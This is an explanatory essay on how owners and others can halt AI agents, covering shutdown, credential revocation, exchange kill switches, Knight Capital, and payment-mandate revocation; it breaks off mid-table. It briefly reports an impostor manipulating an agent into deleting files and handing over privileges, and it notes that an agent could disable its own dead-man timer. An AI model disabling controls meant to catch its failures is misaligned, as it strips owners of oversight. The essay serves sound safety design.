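# Owners' power to stop their AI agents, and its limits

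## What it means for an owner to stop an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools, accounts or payments. Its owner, or principal, is the person or firm it acts for. Owners use agents to answer customers, write software, sort email and buy goods. An agent that goes wrong can keep going wrong until someone stops it. The owner is the obvious person to do so, having started the agent and given it its access. It is an open question whether the owner's power to stop the agent is enough, or whether someone else should have that power too.

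### The parties

Suppose the manager of a print shop with six employees sets up an agent to keep paper and toner in stock. The agent checks stock levels, compares prices, places orders and pays for them from the company's account, up to a monthly limit.

The shop is the owner. The developer is the company that makes the model the agent runs on, and the shop may never deal with it directly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A firm that subscribes to one company's agent may therefore be running another company's model. The services the agent uses are the suppliers' ordering sites, the card company and the cloud company that hosts the agent's program. The agent needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token, to use an account with any of them.

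Third parties are people affected by the agent who neither own it nor willingly deal with it. Examples are a paper merchant whose website becomes very slow because the agent checks its prices every second, and a neighbour who finds a misdirected pallet across his gate. A supplier that accepts the shop's order is not a third party.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, separate an agent's model, which does the planning, from its "harness", the software that turns the model's output into actions. A model set to buy toner produces only a request to buy toner, and the harness places the order. This distinction matters for stopping an agent. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in the article *The Law of Stop* (2026) that because the harness is conventional software, conventional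 measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model produces.

Typing "stop" into the chat window is a weaker measure, because the instruction is just more text for the model to process. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and their agents, describes incidents in which users could not stop an agent through the interface they had used to direct it. In these incidents, a physical or administrative control eventually stopped the agent.

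### Three ways to stop, and what each leaves running

If the manager discovers that the agent has misread a stock sheet and is ordering ten times the paper the shop needs, she can do three things.

An owner can end the agent's running process by closing the program or shutting down the server it runs on. She can also revoke the agent's credentials or mandate, which means withdrawing them before they expire. The mandate is a signed record of what the owner has authorised the agent to buy or do, and within what limits. A service that honours the revocation refuses the agent's later requests. The owner can also cancel outstanding orders one at a time or, if the service offers one, with a cancel-all command, which withdraws every order not yet executed.

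By the time she acts, four pieces of work are under way outside the agent's own process. The card company has accepted a payment for one order. A second order is waiting for the supplier to confirm it. The agent has passed the toner purchase to another agent. It has also set up a job on a separate scheduling service to reorder paper every Monday.

| Work under way | End the process | Withdraw credentials or mandate | Cancel orders |
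|---|---|---|---|
| Payment already accepted | No effect | No effect | No effect; the shop must seek a refund |
| Order awaiting confirmation | Stands | Stands | Withdrawn, if the supplier allows it |
| Toner purchase passed to another agent | Continues, unless the shutdown reaches that agent too | Fails only if that agent depends on what was withdrawn | Withdraws orders already placed; new ones can follow |
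| Monday reorder | Runs on Monday | Runs, but fails if it needs what was withdrawn | Runs on Monday |

The accepted payment is an action in flight, meaning one that another system has accepted but not completed when the owner gives the stop. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to keep agents within their permissions, point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service carrying it out can prevent the effect.

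Worse, the owner may not know what the agent has already done. If the connection timed out before the supplier replied, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Revoking the agent's permission blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the first succeeded. The manager has to ask the supplier, and Zhou and Zhang propose that her system count the paper as possibly bought until she hears back. Suppliers can often recognise a repeated order by a fixed reference number, but this safeguard is less reliable with agents than with ordinary software, because after a timeout an agent may split the order or try another route, and the new attempt will not carry the old number.

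Stopping an agent may not stop the other agents it launched. Reid and colleagues call those that keep running "orphaned" agents. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which shutting down the first agent sends a stop signal to every agent below it. As a fallback, they suggest limiting how long each agent can run and how many can run at once. But an agent launched by another may also be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a worker that serves two independent sources of authority. If one withdraws, killing the worker would wreck the other's work, while leaving it running could let it keep acting on the withdrawn authority. They propose letting the worker continue only after its remaining tasks have been explicitly tied to the authority that is still valid.

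The Monday job is perhaps the easiest of the four to forget, since nothing is visibly running. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the original credential and sees the process exit, but the work still goes ahead because a remote queue had already accepted it. In their test of this, an already scheduled action went through in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task. It also went through when the controller retired the authority at its source but put no barrier at the receiving end. With both measures in place, the receiving end refused the action. The test involved no outside providers, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often commercial services behave this way.

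Using all three controls is the natural response, but the order matters. If the manager cancels the paper order while the agent is still running, the agent may see that paper is low and order again. If she withdraws the supplier login first, and it is the only way into the account, she may have no quick way to cancel anything. The print shop would probably do best to end both agents, delete the Monday job, cancel the open orders and then withdraw the keys. If the keys had been stolen, it would want to withdraw them first.

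Preparation can make an agent easier to stop. If an agent uses the manager's own login, revoking its access locks her out too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions specific to its task and credentials that expire after a set time. Expiry limits how long a forgotten agent can keep using its access, but it doesn't undo an order the agent has already placed.

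### The means of stopping and the right to stop

So far the manager has had both the controls and the right to use them, but someone can have one without the other. Halt authority is the right to decide that an agent must stop, as distinct from the technical means of stopping it. The cloud company could shut down the shop's server, but that does not give it authority over the shop's paper orders. The merchant with the struggling website may have a good reason to want the agent stopped, but can only block it from the site.

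Perez, who found no stop in roughly four-fifths of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides this distinction. The phrase names a device, but stopping an agent is a practice that needs rules about who acts and when. He breaks that practice into four questions.

The first question is what people can interrupt, where, how quickly and with what side effects. He calls these technical affordances, and for the print shop they are the three controls and their gaps. The second is interruption authority, or who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. The third is what evidence justifies a stop, or the "epistemic trigger". For example, is one order for ten times the usual paper enough, or should the manager first check whether a large job has come in? The fourth is "epistemic standing", or whose knowledge counts. The merchant knows his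 website is failing and the manager knows what the agent was told to do, so a rule about stopping must specify whether the merchant's report obliges the manager to act.

Anyone present may stop an escalator by pressing a red button, and the danger is visible and no expertise is needed. Perez finds that an agent can be stopped at no fewer than six places: the model, the connections to tools and services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, their processors and the electricity supply. The party that deploys the agent typically controls the connections, and may control the program's server if it does not rent it. The developer typically controls the model and the servers that run it. An owner's control is therefore partial even when everything works, and stopping the agent at any of these places does not recall a message already sent or a payment already made.

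The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, makes a similar distinction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, treats revocation as the way a principal ends the relationship at common law. Under the proposed framework, revoking an agent's authority would also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of agents further down the chain. The revocation instrument would settle the legal position of anything the agent attempts afterwards, whichever technical control stopped it. That would help the print shop in a dispute with its supplier over an order placed after revocation, but it would not prevent the delivery.

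In business software, it is often unsettled who has the authority to stop an agent. IT Brew frames the question as a choice between the vendor and the customer's chief information officer. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to halt them, but it leaves open who should decide whether to stop an ordinary firm's purchasing agent.

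### The case for leaving the decision with the owner

One good reason to let the owner decide whether to stop an agent is that the owner knows the task. An order for four hundred reams of paper looks like a malfunction to the supplier, but the manager may know that the shop has just won the contract to print a council's election leaflets. Outsiders see an agent's actions without its instructions, so much of what alarms them will have an ordinary explanation.

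An impostor can abuse a stop command. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The services that issued the agent's credentials can check identity much better than the agent can, since they already have an account in the owner's name and a way to verify a login. If complainants and passers-by could also order a halt, each service would need a way to establish who they were and whether they were entitled to ask.

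A needless stop also harms the owner. If the manager stops the agent for a week, the shop runs out of toner and misses a deadline, so she has a reason to check before she acts. A stranger who could stop the agent without suffering the consequences would have much less reason to be careful.

Giving everyone the right to stop a machine also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The comparison has limits, because after the transit authority ran a campaign about the buttons, someone pressed one within about two minutes when the same escalator caught a second rider. Still, an owner who is clearly responsible for an agent cannot assume that stopping it is someone else's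 job.

The remaining argument is that competitors could abuse a rule that let a complaint halt an agent. A rival printer could complain, and so could a supplier that didn't want its customers to compare prices. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, examine the closely related question of whether a platform should be able to bar a user's agent from the user's own account. They observe that the same restriction can both protect safety and shut out competition.

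Zhang and Xu's economic model has three parties, a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which invests before they bargain over the gains. If the platform can veto the agent at will, it can threaten exclusion after the user and provider have invested. They foresee this and invest too little. Giving the user a protected right to employ and dismiss an agent weakens the threat. The result is theoretical, and Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any outsider who can stop somebody else's agent at will.

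The same model also exposes the weak point in the case. When the user has control, part of the harm falls on the platform and on strangers, and the agent provider has too little reason to prevent it. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer a third arrangement, under which agents that meet a verifiable standard are protected from arbitrary exclusion and the platform may still refuse the rest. The print shop's manager is in a comparable position with respect to the merchant's website, since the slowdown costs her nothing. Leaving the decision to stop with the owner is sufficient only if five conditions hold:

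1. The owner knows of the harm.
2. The owner has a control that works.
3. The owner is the person actually holding that control.
4. The owner has reason to use it.
5. The owner uses it in time.

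## Knight Capital and the cancel-all controls on exchanges

On 1 August 2012 the automated trading system of Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, malfunctioned and sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software, not an AI agent, but Knight was in the same position as an agent's owner. Its staff were trying to fix the problem, and the firm was losing its own money. The fullest account of why they did not stop it sooner is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

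### The missed server

The system, called SMARS, was a router that received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading centres until it had bought or sold the full amount. It accounted for roughly one per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares.

Knight was preparing for a retail investor programme that the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on any server that had only the old code.

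By then Power Peg was dangerous to run. A counter had added up the shares traded and stopped the code once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If restarted, Power Peg would keep sending child orders no matter how many had already been filled.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

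Knight had a chance to catch the mistake that morning before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent automated emails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the 9:30 open, over a period about twice as long as the faulty trading would last. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

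### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's platform detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff saw at the open that something was wrong. A large position was building up in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were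 inaccurate that morning.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, since undoing a recent update is a natural response to a malfunction. The new code had kept those servers from running Power Peg, so removing it let the flag on incoming orders start Power Peg on them as well.

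Power Peg processed 212 small retail orders. In response, SMARS made more than 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order, totaling 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The damage did not grow evenly, and Knight realised the loss on the positions it had built up. At the average rate, though, ten minutes spent looking for the cause would have cost about $100 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in under a second, so an automatic block tied to the limit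 could have acted before anyone had read the screen.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and nothing to guide staff in a serious incident. Staff particularly needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC did not find that Knight was technically unable to disconnect SMARS. Knight accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, so its staff had an obvious reason to try a repair first. They had no agreed answer to Perez's question of what evidence justifies a stop, and they seem to have thought they had to find the cause before stopping the system.

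Measured against the five conditions, Knight clearly had reason to act, and it knew from the open that something was wrong, though not what. But it had no control ready to use and did not use one in time. This was partly because it had not prepared. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. In its compliance review, it concluded that its controls met the SEC's requirements without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when results went outside set limits, but Knight had not applied the same idea to SMARS.

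Knight paid a $12 million penalty, accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the "market access" rule, which governs brokers' connections to exchanges. During the incident, Knight had lost the amount of the penalty about every 70 seconds on average. If the prospect of losing $460 million had not led Knight to prepare properly, a somewhat larger fine probably would not have either.

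### How exchanges cancel orders

An order to buy or sell at a set price is open until the exchange matches it with an order from the other side, and the trader can cancel it until then. Once matched, it is a trade, and the trader holds the resulting position. The three controls described here act only on open orders.

A cancel-all works only if someone sends the command. If the trader's computer has crashed, the orders stay open at prices that may soon be out of date, and other traders can accept them.

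Cancel-on-disconnect handles that case by having the exchange monitor the connection. *Cancel On Disconnect*, a documentation page from the crypto exchange Bluefin, describes a feature that withdraws all of a trader's open orders when the exchange detects a lost connection, whether the break is on the trader's side or its own. Traders who trust the feature can offer better prices and larger amounts. But a program can freeze without dropping its connection, which would not trigger the feature.

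A timed cancel-all covers frozen programs too, because it requires the trader's system to keep showing that it is running. Kraken's *cancel_all_orders_after* sets out how this works on one of the larger crypto exchanges:

1. The trader's program sends a request containing a number of seconds, such as 60.
2. A countdown starts in the exchange's own trading engine.
3. The program sends the request again before the time runs out, and the countdown starts afresh.
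4. If the countdown reaches zero, the exchange cancels every order in the account.

Kraken recommends a 60-second timer with a new request every 15 to 30 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* describes almost the same setup, with a request every 15 seconds. The exchange can also tell the trader when the timer will fire. A sample reply in Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X* gives the current time and a trigger time one minute later.

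Suppose a trader has three open orders to buy a coin, at $100, $98 and $95, and the program resets a 60-second timer every 15 seconds. The last reset arrives at 10:00:00, so the timer will fire at 10:01:00. At 10:00:05 the program crashes, so it never sends the reset due at 10:00:15, and the countdown continues. At 10:00:40 the price falls to $100 and someone sells to the trader at that price. At 10:01:00 the timer fires and the exchange cancels the two remaining orders.

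The orders stayed open for 55 seconds after the program crashed, and the trader bought a coin that was falling in price, with no program running to sell it. In general, orders stay open after a crash for the length of the timer minus the time since the last reset. With a 60-second timer reset every 15 seconds, that is between 45 and 60 seconds.

A shorter timer would reduce the exposure but cause more unnecessary cancellations. Kraken's *Dead man's switch*, which covers its futures exchange, recommends settings that let orders survive a brief network failure but not a complete breakdown. In the example, two resets in a row could be missed without cancelling any orders, because the third would still arrive with 15 seconds to spare. With a ten-second timer and resets every five seconds, two missed resets would cancel the trader's orders.

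The timers also have limits that vary by exchange. Huobi introduced one in 2021 that covered only the spot market, where traders buy assets outright, and cancelled at most 500 orders. Kraken's timer stays off after it fires until it receives another request. If a program restarts after a crash and begins trading without setting the timer again, the timer won't cancel its new orders.

| Situation | Cancel-all | Cancel-on-disconnect | Timed cancel-all |
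|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes and the connection drops | Works only if someone sends the command | Cancels once the exchange detects the break | Cancels when the timer runs out |
| Program freezes but stays connected | Works only if someone sends the command | No effect | Cancels when the timer runs out |
| Faulty program keeps trading | Cancels open orders, but the program can send more | No effect | No effect while the resets continue |
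| Trade already executed | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Knight's failure belongs in the third row. SMARS stayed connected throughout, so it could have reset a timer. A cancel-all would have withdrawn its open orders, but SMARS was making almost 90,000 trades a minute and would have sent more straight away. Staff had to stop the program first. They would still have been left with the shares SMARS had already traded, since none of these controls reverses a trade or closes a position. A cancel-all can also leave a position more exposed, because it cancels every order in the account, including any the trader placed to limit losses.

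A timer tests only whether something is still sending resets, so it matters what sends them. According to BitMEX's *Dead Man's Switch enabled for API keys with Order Cancel permissions*, any credential with permission to cancel orders can operate the timer. An owner could give such a credential to a separate supervising program, which would stop sending resets if the trading program crashed or bought too much. But Glama's *cancel_all_orders_after*, a listing in a directory of tools for AI agents, describes an add-on that lets the agent itself set Kraken's timer, or set it to zero and so disable the control meant to catch the agent's own failure.

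### Who else can stop a trader

Regulators in the United States and the European Union require controls of this general kind and assign some of them to parties other than the trader.

The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, is mainly meant to keep bad orders out of the market. Many investors reach an exchange through a broker's connection, using the broker's identification. The rule, adopted in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), makes the broker responsible for limiting the resulting risks. The broker must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains in *Market Access* that the rule effectively bans "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reach the exchange without passing through the broker's checks.

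The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer therefore cannot switch off the broker's limits, even if convinced that a trading program is sound. The National Law Review summarised one exception from 2014 SEC staff guidance. A broker may hand over specific regulatory controls by contract to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. This excludes clients trading for themselves, who are the most like an agent's owner. eCFR's *Title 17*, the government's online index of securities regulations, still listed the rule in July 2026.

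EU rules divide responsibility among the trading firm, its broker and the trading venue (the exchange or similar market). Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires the trading firm to be able to withdraw some or all of its open orders immediately in an emergency, on every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a legal database's copy from December 2024, lists the January 2018 version as applicable, with no known changes. The UK version, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, has the same wording.

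Article 2, reproduced in *General Organisational Requirements*, requires a firm's compliance staff either to have access to the kill function or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether firms needed a single button for all their trading. It replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues at once. ESMA regards the function as essential to orderly markets and to the firm's own risk management.

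Article 21 of the same regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires brokers that give clients direct electronic access to be able to monitor the clients' orders and, in specified cases, block or cancel them automatically.

The venue's powers are in Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). A venue must be able to suspend a trader's access on its own initiative. It must also be able to do so at the request of the member firm, the regulator, a clearing member (a firm that guarantees others' trades) or, if its rules allow, the clearing house. In addition, it must have a kill function of its own for cancelling unexecuted orders, which the article provides for in three circumstances:

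- the firm asks for it, or a client with direct access asks because it is technically unable to delete its own orders;
- the venue's list of open orders contains erroneous duplicates;
- the venue or the regulator has suspended the trader.

Orders like Knight's could well have counted as erroneous duplicates, but the venue would first have had to recognise them. The regulation would at least have required it to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

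Executed trades are harder to undo, even for a venue. Article 18 provides for cancelling them when the venue's own systems malfunction, but not when a trader's program malfunctions. It requires each venue to publish a policy on cancelling orders and trades, so a particular venue's policy may allow cancellation in that case too.

A revision of this regulation is pending. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Final Report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025) describes proposals to recast it, mainly to add rules on circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move sharply. Linklaters' *ESMA finalises rules on SI notification, the volume cap and circuit breakers* reported that ESMA had sent the revised text to the Commission for endorsement. The EU's legal database still listed the 2017 regulation as in force in September 2026.

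The main reason for giving brokers and venues these powers is that a trader's mistake can harm people who had no part in it. In 37 of the stocks affected on 1 August 2012, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than ten per cent. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. A third party who bought from another seller at a price Knight had pushed up could not have stopped SMARS. The SEC said it adopted the market access rule to protect other participants and the financial system, as well as the broker's own solvency. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* quotes the SEC's enforcement co-director, Andrew Ceresney, who also pointed to the speed of modern trading and the scale of the damage when controls fail.

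The American rule relies on brokers as gatekeepers, which leaves a gap when the trading firm is its own broker, as Knight was. Knight's duty to control its market access had applied for over a year by then, but no separate broker stood between SMARS and the exchanges. The EU also gives the venue a kill function, which would cover that case if the venue used it.

A separate gatekeeper does not guarantee good checks, either. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which describes problems found at member firms, lists brokers that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business. Others relied on several control systems without considering them together, so they could miss excessive traffic spread across connections.

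### An agent that uses many services

An exchange records every order a trader places there and whether it is open or executed, so one command can cancel all the open ones. The print shop's agent leaves work with suppliers, the card company, another agent and a scheduling service, and none of these can cancel what the others hold.

If the manager wants a cancel-all, she has to build it herself from a list of every service the agent uses and a working way to cancel at each. Article 12 requires roughly the same of an investment firm that trades on several venues. It also requires the firm to trace each order to its source, which would help the manager too. Without that, if two agents share the shop's account with a supplier, she may have to cancel both agents' orders to be sure of stopping one, or lose time tracing the orders, as Knight's staff did.

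A timed cancel-all would be useful to her if the timer ran at the service. Kraken's countdown runs in the exchange's engine, so it continues when the trader's computer fails, whereas a timer on the shop's server would fail with the server. Every supplier would have to offer one, much as some payment mandates already carry an expiry date. The timer would also need a different length, because a minute makes sense where prices change by the second, but a paper order can safely wait for hours. Cancelling it whenever the office internet connection drops would leave the shop short of paper. A timer at the supplier would not stop the Monday job on the scheduling service.

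Knight's kind of failure is probably the more common worry with AI agents. An agent that has misread a stock sheet is still running and connected, so it would reset any timer on schedule. To catch the error, the resets would have to depend on what the agent had done. For instance, they could come from a separate program that compares the paper ordered with the paper the shop uses. One of the controls the SEC found missing at Knight was a similar comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had gone in.

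A fixed limit that rejects oversized orders would be simpler, and it would act before any harm was done. Article 20 of the EU venue regulation requires venues to reject orders above a maximum value or volume, but also to have a procedure for allowing larger orders at the trader's request. With a similar arrangement, the print shop could still buy four hundred reams for the election leaflets once the manager confirmed the order.

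The safeguard that transfers least well to AI agents is having someone other than the owner who can stop orders. The financial rules bind brokers and trading venues, not paper merchants. A broker sees all the orders a customer sends through it and may have to pay if the customer cannot. A merchant sees only the orders it receives, and it profits from them. If the agent splits an order for ten times the usual amount of paper among ten merchants, each receives an order of normal size. The company that handles the payments is best placed to notice the total and can refuse the payments, but it cannot see anything the agent does without paying.

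## Withdrawing an agent's authority to pay

A payment company can refuse a payment while the agent is still running. The print shop's manager can therefore block a misbehaving agent's payments by telling the company that the agent may no longer spend the shop's money, but only if the companies involved accept such an instruction and check for it before they pay.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules that agents, merchants and payment companies can adopt for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on it now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards.

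### Who signs what

Anyone who receives an AP2 mandate can use its digital signature to check who approved it and whether anyone has altered it. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a banking industry network's description of its own add-on to AP2, lists the names the mandates had in AP2's first version. An Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the owner was away, a Cart Mandate covered purchases she approved on the spot, and a Payment Mandate covered the means of payment. The names have since changed, and version 0.2 has only two types, each of which can be open or closed.

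| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, for the merchant | The items and merchants the agent may choose from | One final basket |
| Payment Mandate, for the payment companies | Limits on the amount, payee and means of payment | The exact amount, payee and means of payment for that basket |

If the owner is present, she sees the final basket and approves the closed mandates herself. If she is away, a purchase runs as follows:

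1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The owner approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. This software signs both mandates, which name the agent's own signing key so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final version.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate of each type with its key and attaches the open ones.
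5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate. If both pass, the payment goes ahead and each company returns a signed receipt.

In one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the company providing the agent makes the signature in step 2 with its own key instead of the owner's. It signs after the owner consents, and merchants have to trust that the company asked her.

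An open mandate can limit the agent to certain merchants, items and quantities, a price range, particular cards and a range of dates. For repeat purchases, it can also set how often and how many times the agent may pay, and the maximum total. Anyone checking a mandate must reject it if it contains a type of limit they do not recognise. In AP2's worked example, an owner authorises one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

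AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or message to take control of an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits to cap its spending.

### Nobody has to check for a withdrawal

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, gives the merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor each a list of checks. These parties verify signatures, match the mandates to the basket and check that the purchase is within the limits. They do not have to check whether the owner has changed her mind, and AP2 defines no message to tell them. None of AP2's four standard error codes for refusing a mandate is for one the owner has withdrawn.

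AP2 relies mainly on expiry instead. It recommends, but does not require, giving an open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish the task. The mandates in its examples last one hour. Expiry ends the agent's authority even if nobody notices a problem or sends a message, like a timed cancel-all that the agent cannot reset.

Expiry also suits some purchases better than others. Another of AP2's examples lets an agent pay once a month, up to twelve times, so the mandate has to remain valid for most of a year. If the owner changed her mind after the second payment, expiry would not prevent the other ten. Even an hour can be too long, since in the sneaker sample data the agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the open one was issued.

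For an owner who wants to act sooner, AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that the shopping agent give her a way to manage active mandates and notify her of what it is doing. Managing them from a separate trusted surface, such as her wallet, is outside the specification. The owner's control therefore depends on software that AP2 treats as a potential attacker. It is safer if ordinary code, rather than the language model, holds the agent's signing key, which AP2 suggests as one possible design. That code could erase the key, and the agent could then not close any more mandates. Mandates already closed would remain valid, and the owner would have to trust the company to have erased the key.

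A payment company can also refuse to honour the payment token. AP2 allows credential providers, card networks and processors to invalidate tokens they have already issued, although it mentions this as a defence against agents that spend the same mandate twice. A wallet could use this to offer its customers a stop button, but AP2 does not require one.

Adding revocation to AP2 would probably not be very hard. Mandates use a digital credential format called SD-JWT VC and may carry any field defined for it, including a status field that can point to a published list of withdrawn credentials. Any company that enforces a budget must also keep a running total for each mandate, and it could record a withdrawal there. But AP2 has no rule requiring everyone to check for withdrawals, so an owner who publishes one cannot know whether a particular merchant will see it. BIAN made a similar complaint about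 version 0.1, under which removing an agent from the approved list required a manual update at every payment processor.

### Agent tokens on a card network

Visa designed its agent payment service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, so that the agent must return to Visa for each purchase. The agent holds a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent. The owner uses a passkey, a login secured by her own device, to approve an instruction to buy something. When the agent is ready to buy, it asks Visa for payment credentials for a specific merchant and amount. Visa compares this request with the owner's instruction, and later compares the merchant's charge with the request.

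The owner can change or cancel her instruction. If she cancels it before the agent asks for credentials, the agent's request should no longer match an instruction, and Visa can refuse it. AP2 has a similar checkpoint when the credential provider releases a token, but it doesn't define how the owner's cancellation would reach the provider. Visa describes its service as still in development and deployment, so it may work differently in practice.

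Visa's technical page for the cancellation request, *Cancel a Purchase Intent*, is marked as a pilot. The request must include the cardholder's identity, how and when she was verified, and details of the device. This should make it hard for an impostor to cancel someone else's purchase.

Cancellation still goes through the agent. According to Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns, the agent sends the cancellation when the customer abandons a purchase "before payment credentials have been used". A malfunctioning agent may not send it, so it would be safer for the company providing the agent to have separate software do so. Visa also lets an intermediary, which it calls an agent enabler, hold the registration and connect to Visa on behalf of several agent companies. The owner's cancellation would then have to pass through both the agent company and the enabler.

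Visa also requires agent companies to join a registry, which it uses to validate an agent's signature whenever the agent requests credentials. Visa could presumably cut an agent off for every customer at once by removing it from the registry. That would be useful if the agent were defective, but far too broad a response to one print shop's mistaken toner order.

An owner who cannot get the agent or its provider to cooperate can turn to her bank. Blocking the token is better than blocking the card. StraitsX's *Token Lifecycle*, a support page from a payments company with its own card programme, explains that a suspended or deleted token cannot be used for payments, but the card still works. A suspended token can be reactivated later.

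Replacing the card may not stop the agent's payments. Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, a guide to the tokens that merchants store for repeat customers, explains that when a cardholder replaces a lost card, Mastercard moves the existing token to the new card number. Customers usually want this because it keeps their subscriptions running. If agent tokens work the same way, an owner who reports her card lost to get rid of an agent could soon find the agent paying with the new card. Closing the card account can deactivate the token, but it also stops every other payment from that account.

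Banks can also block particular merchants. ServiceNow's *Visa Spoke*, documentation for software that connects to Visa's systems, describes stop instructions that apply to named merchants for a set period. These would work well against an unwanted subscription, but an agent free to choose among ten merchants could buy from one that wasn't blocked.

### One purchase from mandate to delivery

Suppose the manager wants four toner cartridges. At 9:00 she signs open mandates that let the agent buy them from either of two merchants, for up to $400 on the company card, before 17:00. At 9:20 the agent finds them for $360 and closes the mandates. The credential provider releases a token, the merchant accepts the order, and its bank approves the charge. At 10:00 the manager learns that the printer is beyond repair and withdraws the agent's authority to pay.

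The bank's approval only reserves the $360. The merchant collects it later, in a step called capture, and many merchants wait until they are ready to ship. Here the merchant captures the payment at 15:00 and ships the toner the next morning.

| When the manager withdraws authority | What it can still achieve | What she has to do about the toner |
|---|---|---|
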